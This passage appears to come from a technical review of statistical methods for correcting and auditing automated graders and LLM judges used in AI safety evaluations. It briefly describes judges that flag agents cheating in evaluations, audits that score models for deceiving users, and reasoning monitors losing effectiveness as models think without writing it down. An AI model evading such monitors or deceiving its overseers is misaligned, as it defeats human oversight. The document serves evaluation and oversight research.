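PPI is more precise when the labels come from the evaluation itself, but it can fail badly with older labels. Suppose a team takes the 500 labelled responses from Lin and colleagues, 37.2% of them harmful, and uses them to correct a new collection in which the classifier flagged 20%. If its sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, the true rate is 7.4%, and the methods give:

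| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| No correction | 20.0% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 7.4% |
| PPI with λ = 1 | 12.0% |
| Tuned PPI | 21.1% |

The tuned estimate is even further from the truth than the raw rate, because it starts from the human rate in a sample where harm is far more common. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a true rate of 50% and varied the rate among the labelled outputs from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate was the only one that stayed unbiased across that range.

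The corrected rate stays unbiased only if the grader makes each kind of mistake as often on the new outputs as on the labelled ones. If the classifier's false positive rate on the new collection were 5% instead of 13.7%, a raw rate of 20% would mean that about 16% of outputs were harmful, but the team would still report 7.4%. A new attack or a model that explains its refusals differently could easily cause a change of that size. In the results of Lin and colleagues, the classifier flagged only 0.58% of one model's responses, which the formula would convert to a harmful rate of −15.5%.

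Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group's rate, and combining the results. That would help with a grader that wrongly flags long refusals, but each group needs its own labels. A fresh random sample avoids both problems, and the team can then use tuned PPI.

### Correcting two models with one set of labels

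Reusing error rates is most tempting when a team compares models. It already has labels for the current model, and it would like to correct the next one without paying for more. If both models share one set of error rates, the false alarms cancel and the corrected difference becomes

corrected difference = raw difference / J.

Dividing the raw difference by J recovers the true difference if the grader has the same error rates on both models. If the error rates differ, the division also enlarges the part of the difference that they cause. In the earlier example of two models that refuse everything, the one that explains its refusals had a raw attack success rate 20 points higher because of false alarms. Dividing by a shared J of 0.85 would increase that gap to about 24 points, although the true difference is zero.

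Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case where the correction made a wrong result much worse. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 717 biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Mistral Large judged whether each model's reasoning led to the right answer, without seeing the answer the model had chosen. The reference labels came from the answer key. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

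| Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to correct answers | 74.6% | 98.8% |
| Specificity | 34.8% | 39.5% |
| Youden's J | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 69.9% | 82.6% |

Gemma was actually 4.8 points better than Qwen, but the judge rejected a quarter of Gemma's correct answers and almost none of Qwen's. As a result, Gemma's raw score was 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with Qwen's error rates widened the gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. A reader would have concluded with great confidence that Gemma was much worse than Qwen.

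Fiedler derives the error from using model B's rates to correct model A:

bias = [ A's true rate × (A's sensitivity − B's) − (1 − A's true rate) × (A's specificity − B's) ] / B's J.

For Gemma, this gives about −46 points. The actual error was −52, and chance in the calibration questions probably accounts for the rest.

Labels for both models removed the false confidence but didn't give a useful answer. Rogan–Gladen with separate error rates estimated the difference at −0.2 points, with an interval from −63.5 to +52.8. Tuned PPI got the direction right but put Gemma 14 to 15 points ahead, and its intervals excluded the true lead of 4.8. Tuned PPI relies mostly on the labelled questions when J is this low, and Fiedler used only one random split, so Gemma may have scored unusually well on the labelled third by chance.

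Sharing labels between models doesn't solve the problem for PPI either. Fiedler shows that a shared-label version of PPI is unbiased only if λ equals 1/J, and with that value it becomes the Rogan–Gladen formula.

Fiedler proposes two checks before anyone trusts a corrected comparison: whether each model's J is large enough to give a stable estimate, and whether the difference between the two J values is close to zero, given its uncertainty. On the biology questions, that difference was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13, which rules out shared error rates. Both checks need some labels for each model, so they save less labelling effort than hoped. Fiedler also asks researchers to publish sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, and to state whether the models shared a calibration set.

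A shared correction can mislead even when the models pass the second check. On MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions, the two models were practically equal and the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The difference in J can also be zero when the grader has higher sensitivity for one model and higher specificity for the other, so the check should cover each error rate as well as their sum.

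### New versions of the same model

Correcting a new version's results with grader error rates measured on an older version can make estimates less accurate. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested this on 20 pairs of successive coding agents, using three judges and 250 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, with automated tests providing the reference labels. The raw difference between versions was off by 3.8 points on average. After Li corrected the new version's results with the judges' error rates on the old version, the average error rose to 19.5 points.

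Li's algebra explains how a correction can do this. Call the part of the judged difference that comes from changed error rates δ. Then

error without correction = δ − (1 − J) × true difference,

error with the old version's rates = δ / J,

where J is the old version's. Suppose J is 0.5, the new version is really 2 points better, and changed error rates add 3 points to its score. The raw comparison shows a 4-point improvement, which is 2 points too high. The correction turns it into an 8-point improvement, 6 points too high. Successive versions are often close in quality, so there is little shrinkage to repair and the division mainly enlarges δ.

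A small habit in how an agent works can change a grader's error rate. In Li's tests on customer-service agents, one judge penalised a habit that the official scoring ignored, and this reversed a nine-point difference between two agents.

Li recommends labelling current outputs from both versions on the same tasks and applying PPI to the difference. But a judge saves even fewer labels here than it does for a single rate. Both versions usually succeed and fail on the same tasks, so there are few differences for the judge to detect. Under simplifying assumptions, including equal variances for the two versions, Li shows that

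gain for a difference = gain for a single rate × (1 − r) / (1 − e),

where r is the correlation between the two versions' results across tasks and e is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. Suppose the judge makes 100 labels worth 150 for a single rate, a gain of 0.5. If r is 0.7 and e is 0.3, the gain for the difference is about 0.21, so 100 labelled tasks are worth 121. In the coding data, the judges narrowed the interval by only 5% when 80 tasks had labels, about as much as nine more labelled tasks would have.

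### Estimating the grader's bias and the result together

The corrections above first measure the grader and then adjust the result. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose doing both in one regression. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. Their method treats people and automatic graders alike as graders whose strictness can differ. For two graders and two models, the basic equation is

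φ = b₀ + b₁ × grader + b₂ × model,

where "grader" is +1 for the automatic grader and −1 for the human, and "model" is +1 for model A and −1 for model B. The value φ is a position on a hidden quality scale, and the regression also estimates the cut-offs that divide this scale into scores from 1 to 10. The automatic grader's leniency compared with the human is 2b₁, and model A's lead over model B is 2b₂.

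In an example with simulated data, two models each answer 50 questions, and a researcher and an automatic grader both score all 100 answers. A regression on these scores shows that the automatic grader is stricter than the researcher and that model A is better than model B. A team could therefore choose model A and separately decide whether to make the grader's prompt more lenient.

The regression is Bayesian, so it starts with a broad range of plausible values for each coefficient and narrows the range using the data. *LLM judges on trial*, the UK AI Security Institute's short guide to the method, explains that this avoids overcommitting to a single estimate when data are noisy or scarce. It adds that the same approach works for yes-or-no verdicts and for counts of mistakes.

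For yes-or-no verdicts, φ is the logarithm of the odds that a grader calls an output harmful. Suppose people call 10% of model A's outputs harmful and 20% of model B's, and an automatic grader doubles the odds for both. It will flag about 18% of A's outputs and 33% of B's. The gap grows from 10 percentage points to 15, but the ratio between the two models' odds is unchanged, so the regression can attribute the whole increase to the grader.

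The basic equation assumes that the grader is equally strict with both models, an assumption that failed in Fiedler's biology example. Dubois and colleagues handle this by adding a separate term for each combination of grader and model. They use these terms to look for graders that favour their own model's answers, but the terms can also detect differences in strictness that have any other cause.

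Leaving those terms out is risky when there are a few hundred human labels and thousands of automatic verdicts. The equation then has a single estimate of model A's lead, which the automatic verdicts largely determine. If the automatic verdicts show a smaller gap between the models than the human labels do, or favor the other model, the human labels are too few to change the estimate much. With the terms included, the estimate of which model people judge better depends mainly on the human labels, so the grader saves less work.

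The method can also show why graders disagree. In another simulated example, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, which suggests serious disagreement. When Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average strictness from the predicted scores, alpha rose substantially. Most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in strictness, which a team can correct for, rather than random noise. For larger studies, Dubois and colleagues let individual graders vary around separate averages for people and machines, so that estimates for graders with few scores also use data from other graders of the same type.

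All the paper's examples use simulated data, so they show how to interpret the regression but not how well it recovers the truth from real evaluations.

### What multiplying by precision corrects

Multiplying a raw rate by the grader's precision, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* does, removes false alarms but leaves out missed harm. To get the true rate, a team must also divide by sensitivity:

true rate = raw rate × precision / sensitivity.

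In the running example, where the raw rate is 20% and the true rate is 7.4%, precision is about 37%. Multiplying the raw rate by precision gives 7.3%, and the remaining 0.1 percentage points are harmful outputs that the grader missed. If sensitivity were 50%, this method would give only half the true rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* doesn't provide the data needed to estimate sensitivity or apply a Rogan–Gladen correction, because nobody labelled the outputs that its first grader had passed.

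Precision depends on the base rate, so a precision figure measured on one sample can be wrong for another. Here, using the classifier's 81% precision from the labelled sample would give a corrected rate of 16%, more than twice the true rate.

Many attack success rates count requests with at least one flagged output. Multiplying such a rate by precision estimates how often an attacker would succeed by using one flagged output per request. This estimate can be far below the share of requests that produced at least one harmful output. The precision also needs to weight each request equally, because otherwise a few requests with many flagged outputs can dominate it.

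Rogan–Gladen doesn't solve this by itself, because a grader's error rates for whole requests differ from its error rates for single outputs. With 20 independent attempts per request, the running example's grader would flag at least one output on 95% of the requests that the model always refused. Its J for requests would be at most 0.05, too low for any correction. A team can still correct the share of harmful outputs at a fixed number of attempts, but it needs people to read the flagged outputs to find out how many requests the attack really broke.

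## Auditing a grader while it is in use

The accuracy of a corrected rate depends on the error rates used to calculate it, and those can change once a grader is in daily use, marking outputs from new models. A team can track them by having people read some of the outputs every week or month. The team has to decide which outputs people should read and which changes require a full new check.

### Flagged outputs and passed ones

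Suppose a grader flags 2,000 outputs and passes a million in one month. People read 200 of the flagged outputs and find 100 harmful. The grader's precision is therefore about 50%, with a 95% interval from 43% to 57%, which means between 860 and 1,140 of the 2,000 flagged outputs are harmful. Reading the other 1,800 would give the exact number.

Misses turn up only among the million passed outputs. Suppose people read 300 of those at random and find no harm. If a share m of the passed outputs is harmful, the probability of a clean result from n checks is (1 − m)^n, which falls to 5% when m is about 3/n. This gives a simple rule:

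95% upper bound on the share missed ≈ 3 / n.

If 300 checks of outputs the grader passed find none that are harmful, the bound is 1%, so up to 10,000 in a million could still be harmful. The grader caught about 1,000 harmful outputs, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from 9% to 100%.

If the checks find one miss, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3. The rule also assumes that readers recognise every harmful output they see. If they notice only 80%, then 300 checks count as only 240, and the bound when no misses are found rises to 1.25%.

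To show that the grader catches at least half of the harm, the team would need to show that it missed no more than 1,000 harmful outputs, which takes 3,000 checks that find no misses. The team will probably get that result only if the true number is far lower. 3,000 checks would find no misses 74% of the time if there were 100 among the million outputs, but only 5% of the time if there were 1,000. Few teams can read 3,000 outputs at once, but a team can add up its monthly checks as long as the grader and the kind of output stay the same. Ten months of 300 checks with no misses found would give the same bound on the average miss rate.

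How a team should divide its labels between flagged and passed outputs depends on how it uses the grader. If a flag blocks an answer to a customer, false alarms do immediate damage, so the team should read flagged outputs often. If the team wants to claim that its model rarely does harm, one or two hundred flagged outputs are enough to estimate precision, and most of the remaining labels should go to passed outputs.

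### Reading suspicious outputs first

Random checks find few misses when harm is rare. A team can find more by concentrating on passed outputs that look suspicious, such as those with scores just below the threshold, as long as it weights the labels as in the first validation. In this invented example, the threshold is 0.5 and people label 1,000 of the million passed outputs:

| | Score from 0.2 to 0.5 | Score below 0.2 |
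|---|---|---|
| Passed outputs | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Labelled | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful among the labelled | 25 | 0 |
| Outputs that each label represents | 20 | 1,980 |
| Estimated misses | 500 | 0 |
| 95% upper bound on misses | about 700 | about 5,900 |

The weighted estimate is 500 misses. Without weights, 25 harmful outputs in 1,000 labels would give an estimate of 25,000. The weighted estimate is fragile, though, because a single harmful output among the low-scoring outputs would have added 1,980 to it.

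If the team had drawn all 1,000 labels at random and there were 500 misses, it would have had a 61% chance of finding none. Its upper bound would then have been tighter, at 3,000 misses, but it would have had no examples to learn from. A team that needs to know both how a grader fails and how often should therefore reserve some labels for oversampling, which is better for finding failures, and some for random sampling, which gives a tighter bound on their number.

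*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide to analysing the records that AI agents and chatbots leave behind, suggests other ways to find suspicious cases. A team can run a keyword search alongside a judge and read the cases where the two disagree. It can also start with a broad search, for example for any use of the internet, and have people check the results for cheating.

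*AURA* (Zhang and Hung, 2026) automates the choice of which comparisons by a pairwise judge people should check. It sends people the most uncertain comparisons first and uses their answers to update its estimate of where the judge can be trusted. This should find errors efficiently, but it gives low priority to mistakes that look certain. Such mistakes can be common, since several of the safety classifiers Liu and colleagues tested made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence.

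### What should trigger a new check

Once a grader or the outputs it grades change significantly, earlier checks that found no problems are no longer good evidence that the grader is reliable. A team can detect the effect of a change to the grader with little work by having each version grade the same fixed set of outputs. That set doesn't help when the outputs being graded change, so people have to label new ones.

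| Change | New check |
|---|---|
| New grader version, prompt or threshold | Grade the fixed set again and have people read every changed verdict |
| New generator, or a new version of the old one | Label some of its flagged and passed outputs |
| New language | Have fluent speakers label outputs in that language |
| New attack or defence | Label outputs produced with it, including late attempts |
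| Unexplained change in the share flagged | Label fresh outputs from both groups |

Replacing the judge model can shift every score. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, inserted failures into recorded AI coding sessions and had several judges rate their severity, using 2,904 records in all. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give more severe ratings, and Claude Sonnet and Opus milder ones. If a team sends every session above a certain severity to human reviewers, switching between these judges would change how many sessions the reviewers read, even if the agents behaved exactly as before. Dubois and colleagues recommend revalidating the whole setup after any change of judge model, because models respond differently to the same rubric and prompt.

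For yes-or-no labels, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends a fixed set of 30 to 50 items as large enough to detect a change of 0.05 in Cohen's kappa. That seems optimistic. When the two labels are equally common, such a change can come from altered verdicts on 2.5% of items, and a set of 50 would contain no affected items 28% of the time. A set of 300 would contain seven or eight on average. Once people have labelled the extra items, the team can reuse them with little effort. The guide also sensibly recommends including borderline items, whose verdicts are the most likely to change, and deciding in advance how much change is acceptable.

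Auditors can also track the share of outputs flagged, which takes little effort. If a grader usually flags 200 of 100,000 outputs a week, chance alone would keep most weekly counts between about 172 and 228. A week with 300 flags needs an explanation, but auditors can't tell from the count whether harmful outputs or false alarms increased. The grader can also become less accurate without the count changing, because extra misses and extra false alarms can cancel out.

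*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends statistical tracking of this kind, together with a formal review when people override more than a set share of a judge's verdicts, such as 15%. But if people see only flagged outputs, the override rate is one minus the judge's precision, so it rises as harmful outputs become rarer, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. A team should therefore track overrides of flagged and passed outputs separately.

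### Planted test cases

A team can also plant outputs with known labels among the ordinary ones and count how many the grader catches. This measures sensitivity without a search for rare harmful outputs, and it quickly reveals a broken prompt or a failed software update. If the grader catches all 60 planted outputs, the rule of three puts its sensitivity to outputs of that kind at 95% or higher. The team can plant outputs in the human readers' queue too, to measure how many the readers miss.

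Real failures can be much harder to spot than planted ones. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of the written rules that guide AI coding agents, tested how well three Claude models find statements that no longer match the state of a project. Each model made three separate searches for 47 real errors of this kind and 20 planted ones.

| Model | Planted errors found per search | Real errors found per search |
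|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 65.0% | 26.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80.0% | 49.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.3% | 41.1% |

A team that used the planted cases to choose a model would have picked Opus, although Sonnet found more of the real errors. Opus had delegated reading files to Haiku, which may explain why it found fewer. Using the planted cases to correct for missed errors would also have produced an underestimate. Opus found about 19 real errors per search, and dividing by its 83.3% sensitivity to planted errors gives 23, less than half the true number.

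The nine searches together missed 12 of the 47 real errors. They raised only eight false alarms in total, so someone who checked only the reported errors would have thought the searches nearly perfect.

The kind of planted error matters too. The searches found only a third of the planted errors that involved a wrong description of what a script does or an outdated deadline. Planted cases are therefore more useful if they include subtle failures and the team reports results for each kind separately. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) offers a software tool for testing judges. Dubois and colleagues suggest using it as a source of synthetic cases when some grades are rare. Real failures that people found earlier are better test material when available, and they become more valuable as the model improves.

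### When a better model makes the audit worse

Many tasks have several requirements, and a team may use a separate grader for each. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) examines checks of one such grader on fresh outputs from a model in training, using labels that record only whether the whole task succeeded. As the model learns to meet the grader's requirement, these checks reveal less about the grader, until even a perfect one looks useless. Cieślak and Łubiński call this "on-policy audit collapse" ("policy" is the usual term for the model being trained).

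In one experiment, a model solved school maths problems and had to put its final answer in a box. A solution succeeded if it was both correct and had the box, but one grader, the format grader, checked only for the box. Early in training, most failed solutions had no box, so an accurate format grader scored successes above failures. After training, nearly every solution had a box and failures were due to wrong answers, which the format grader could not distinguish from correct ones.

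The audit measured the grader's AUC for separating successes from failures. Let q be the share of failures that already meet the grader's requirement. The AUC then splits into two parts:

AUC = (1 − q) × A_own + q × A_cross.

A_own is the probability that the grader scores a success above a failure with no box, the kind of failure it was built to detect. A_cross is the probability that it scores a success above a failure that has a box but a wrong answer. A perfect format grader has an A_own of 1. Its A_cross is 0.5, because it gives all boxed solutions the same score and ties count as half. If q is the share of failures that have a box but a wrong answer, its measured AUC is 1 − q/2.

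| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions with a box | 42% | 98% |
| Solutions that succeed | 30% | 65% |
| Failures that have a box (q) | 16% | 96% |
| Measured AUC of a perfect format grader | 0.922 | 0.519 |
| Measured AUC of the trained format grader | 0.919 | 0.506 |
| Trained grader's A_own | 0.997 | 0.995 |

The trained grader performed its own task almost as well as before, but its measured AUC had fallen to about chance. In another experiment, a model designed engines that had to be physically feasible and meet a mass requirement. As the share of failed designs that were feasible rose from about 33% to 97%, the measured AUC of a perfect feasibility grader fell from 0.833 to 0.515.

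Knowing q doesn't rescue the measurement. Because A_cross must lie between 0 and 1, the possible values of A_own run from

(AUC − q) / (1 − q) to AUC / (1 − q),

cut off at 0 and 1. For the trained format grader before training, this puts A_own at 0.90 or higher. After training, every value from 0 to 1 fits the measured AUC, so the grader could have been perfect or could have ranked every unboxed solution above every success. This complete loss of information occurs whenever q is at least as large as both the AUC and one minus the AUC.

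The audit can even give a worse grader the higher score. Suppose grader A is better at detecting its own requirement, but grader B's scores also contain some information about the other requirement. B will get the higher AUC once q exceeds

q* = A's lead on A_own / (A's lead on A_own + B's lead on A_cross).

In the engine experiment, a perfect feasibility grader scored 0.034 higher than a trained one on A_own and 0.019 lower on A_cross, so the two would tie at q* = 0.64. The actual q was 0.97, and the audit ranked the trained grader above the perfect one, with AUCs of 0.532 and 0.515. This didn't happen in the maths experiment, where the trained grader had no advantage on A_cross. In general, the scores that best predict success on the whole task maximise this AUC, so anyone who uses it to pick graders will come to favour those that mix the requirements together.

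### Retraining on the wrong failures

A team that sees a falling AUC may decide to retrain the grader on fresh outputs. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on programs for processing heart recordings, which had to stay within limits on delay, computing cycles and memory. A grader checked those limits. Versions of Llama and Phi wrote the programs, and the grader was either a small neural network or a set of decision trees. The next table shows how well each version of the grader detected programs that broke the limits, measured as AUC on outputs from before the generator's training:

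| Grader | Llama, network | Llama, trees | Phi, network | Phi, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Retrained on fresh outputs, labelled for overall success | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.908 | 0.519 |
| Retrained on fresh outputs, labelled for the limits | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| The same, with an equal number of old outputs added | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

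Labels for overall success did the most damage because they taught the grader to reject programs that stayed within the limits but failed for other reasons. Correct labels solved most of the problem, but fresh outputs contained so few programs over the limits that one of the four graders still lost much of its ability to recognise them. Adding old outputs, which included many such programs, prevented this loss in all four graders.

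Retraining on overall success also lowered AUC by 0.29 to 0.51 on outputs from Gemma, a generator that had played no part in the retraining. When the retrained grader screened 16 candidate programs before another step chose one, the share of chosen programs that broke the limits rose by 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points, and the share that succeeded fell by 2 to 6 points. Cieślak and Łubiński had registered six predictions before running this study, and five held. The one that failed was that retraining would raise the measured AUC for Phi, which had prompted the retraining, by at least 0.05 with both kinds of grader.

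In a further simulation, an automatic rule retrained a grader on overall success whenever its measured AUC dropped by 0.05. The rule triggered retraining in all four cases, although each original grader still had an AUC of 1.000 on the limits. After retraining, the average AUC on the limits was 0.719.

### Keeping old failures

The remedy is to measure a grader on outputs that fail the specific requirement it checks, and to keep such outputs in any retraining data. The team needs labels for each requirement, not only for overall success. Finding new failures takes more work as the model improves. To collect 100 solutions without a box, the team in the maths example would have to examine about 120 failed solutions before training and 2,500 afterwards. In the heart-recording study, some groups of new outputs contained no failures of the relevant requirement.

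Stored failures avoid this cost. If the team can't measure A_own on them directly, it can build two test sets with different known values of q and solve the formula for A_own and A_cross. For example, if the AUC is 0.90 at q = 0.2 and 0.60 at q = 0.8, then A_own is 1 and A_cross is 0.5. Both sets must contain the same kinds of failure, in different proportions, or the answer will be wrong. Cieślak and Łubiński describe one case where A_own dropped from 0.965 to 0.821 on an unfamiliar kind of output. The team therefore still needs some recent failures to check that the stored ones resemble them.

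An experiment on emotions in text suggests that the choice of old examples matters. When only eight examples that failed the requirement the grader checks remained in its training data, its AUC on that requirement was 0.545. Adding 80 random examples raised the AUC only to 0.550, while adding 80 examples of the missing failures raised it to 0.606. With all the original data, the AUC was 0.679.

The formula holds for any grader audited in this way, but the evidence on retraining is narrow. It comes mainly from one set of programs and one requirement that a computer can check exactly, and none of the retrained graders was a large language model. A falling AUC can also signal a real problem. In one experiment, an optimiser found engine designs that a grader rated 99.99% feasible, although only 1.8% of them were feasible.

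A safety rubric could have the same problem. Suppose an answer about self-harm must contain no dangerous instructions and must point the user to help. Once the model rarely gives dangerous instructions, almost every failed answer will fail because it doesn't mention help. If a fresh sample contains only five answers with dangerous instructions and the grader catches all five, its sensitivity to such answers could still be as low as 55%. The team should keep the dangerous answers from older versions of the model and have the grader grade them again at every check.

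### What developers and institutes do

Developers rely on judges for some of their most prominent safety claims. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the tests behind the release, Anthropic calls the model its "most aligned model to date" on an automated behavioural audit. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the method, each model goes through 2,300 sessions built from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. One model plays the user and simulates the tools, and a separate judge scores the tested model's behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions.

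Comparing models this way requires the judge's error rates on each model, which are hard to measure on fresh sessions when the behaviour is rare. If a model deceives its user in 0.5% of sessions, 2,300 sessions contain about 12 examples, and a judge that caught all 12 could still have a sensitivity of only 78%. Other evidence reduces the dependence on one judge. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used reports from pilot users, automated monitoring and outside testers, and used Petri, its auditing tool, to make external comparisons.

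Dubois and colleagues publish error rates for the grader in their guide's worked example, which looks for refusals by agents in cybersecurity tests. On 400 samples, the grader had an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting refusals and chose the right one of four categories 99.0% of the time. If refusal is the positive class, that F1 score implies that the grader made one mistake and that at least half of the agents refused. The guide names GPT-5 as the grader but attributes the scores to Claude Sonnet 4, so it's unclear which model they describe. A single researcher labelled the samples, which the guide justifies because refusal is fairly objective. Scores this high would be surprising for a grader that judged harm.

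After reading the grader's mistakes on the validation set, the researchers widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include cases where an agent gave up and called the task unsolvable. They then reran the grader on the same set, so any accuracy measured in that second run will tend to be too high.

AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes an earlier study of 6,390 attempts at hacking exercises by agents built on nine models. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, so its pass rate understated what it could do. The description gives no error rates for the methods used to identify refusals. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, which introduces the newer guide, treats checking the grader against human labels as a separate step, with several labellers for subjective questions such as harm.

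CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses language models to look for agents that cheat in its evaluations, because it has too many records for people to read. It found that these models were more reliable when given the intended solution to each task. NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI, expects evaluators to keep combining automated review with manual inspection, for example by having models select records for people to read.

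Google published advice on auditing judges in October 2026. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports three recommendations: grading the same output several times, measuring agreement with experts after correcting for chance, and using separate judges for separate criteria along with at least two different models. Google also suggests that comparing two models' scores can reveal a deteriorating judge without immediate human review. Judges often make the same errors, so this comparison can supplement regular human checks but can't replace them.

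*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* found that among 36 healthcare studies that used people to validate a judge, the median number of people was only three.

Some graders read a model's written reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's researchers expect such monitoring to become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An unchanged grader that worked on an older model could therefore miss more on a newer one.

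Anthropic's interpretability team is developing monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Some use tools that translate this activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors of this kind in production. Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### What a report must disclose

*DART* (2026), a study of training that can make a model's explanations more harmful, is a good example of disclosure. It compares its judge with the consensus of two people on 200 cases and reports all four counts: 82 harmful cases caught, 20 missed, 15 false alarms and 83 harmless cases passed. These counts give a sensitivity of 80%, a false positive rate of 15% and a Youden's J of 0.65, and they let a reader estimate the judge's precision at any other base rate. The paper also describes the judge's typical misses and false alarms.

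Any result that depends on a learned grader should come with:

- the exact version of the grader, its prompt or rubric, and its threshold;
- the four counts against human labels, separately for each model, attack and language compared;
- how the team chose the labelled outputs, including how many flagged and passed outputs each label represents;
- how many people labelled each output, whether they saw the grader's verdict, and how often they agreed;
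- the number of attempts per request and the rule for choosing which output counts;
- the raw rate, the corrected rate and an interval that includes uncertainty about the grader;
- an upper bound on the harmful outputs that the grader passed;
- the date of the last human check and what has changed since.
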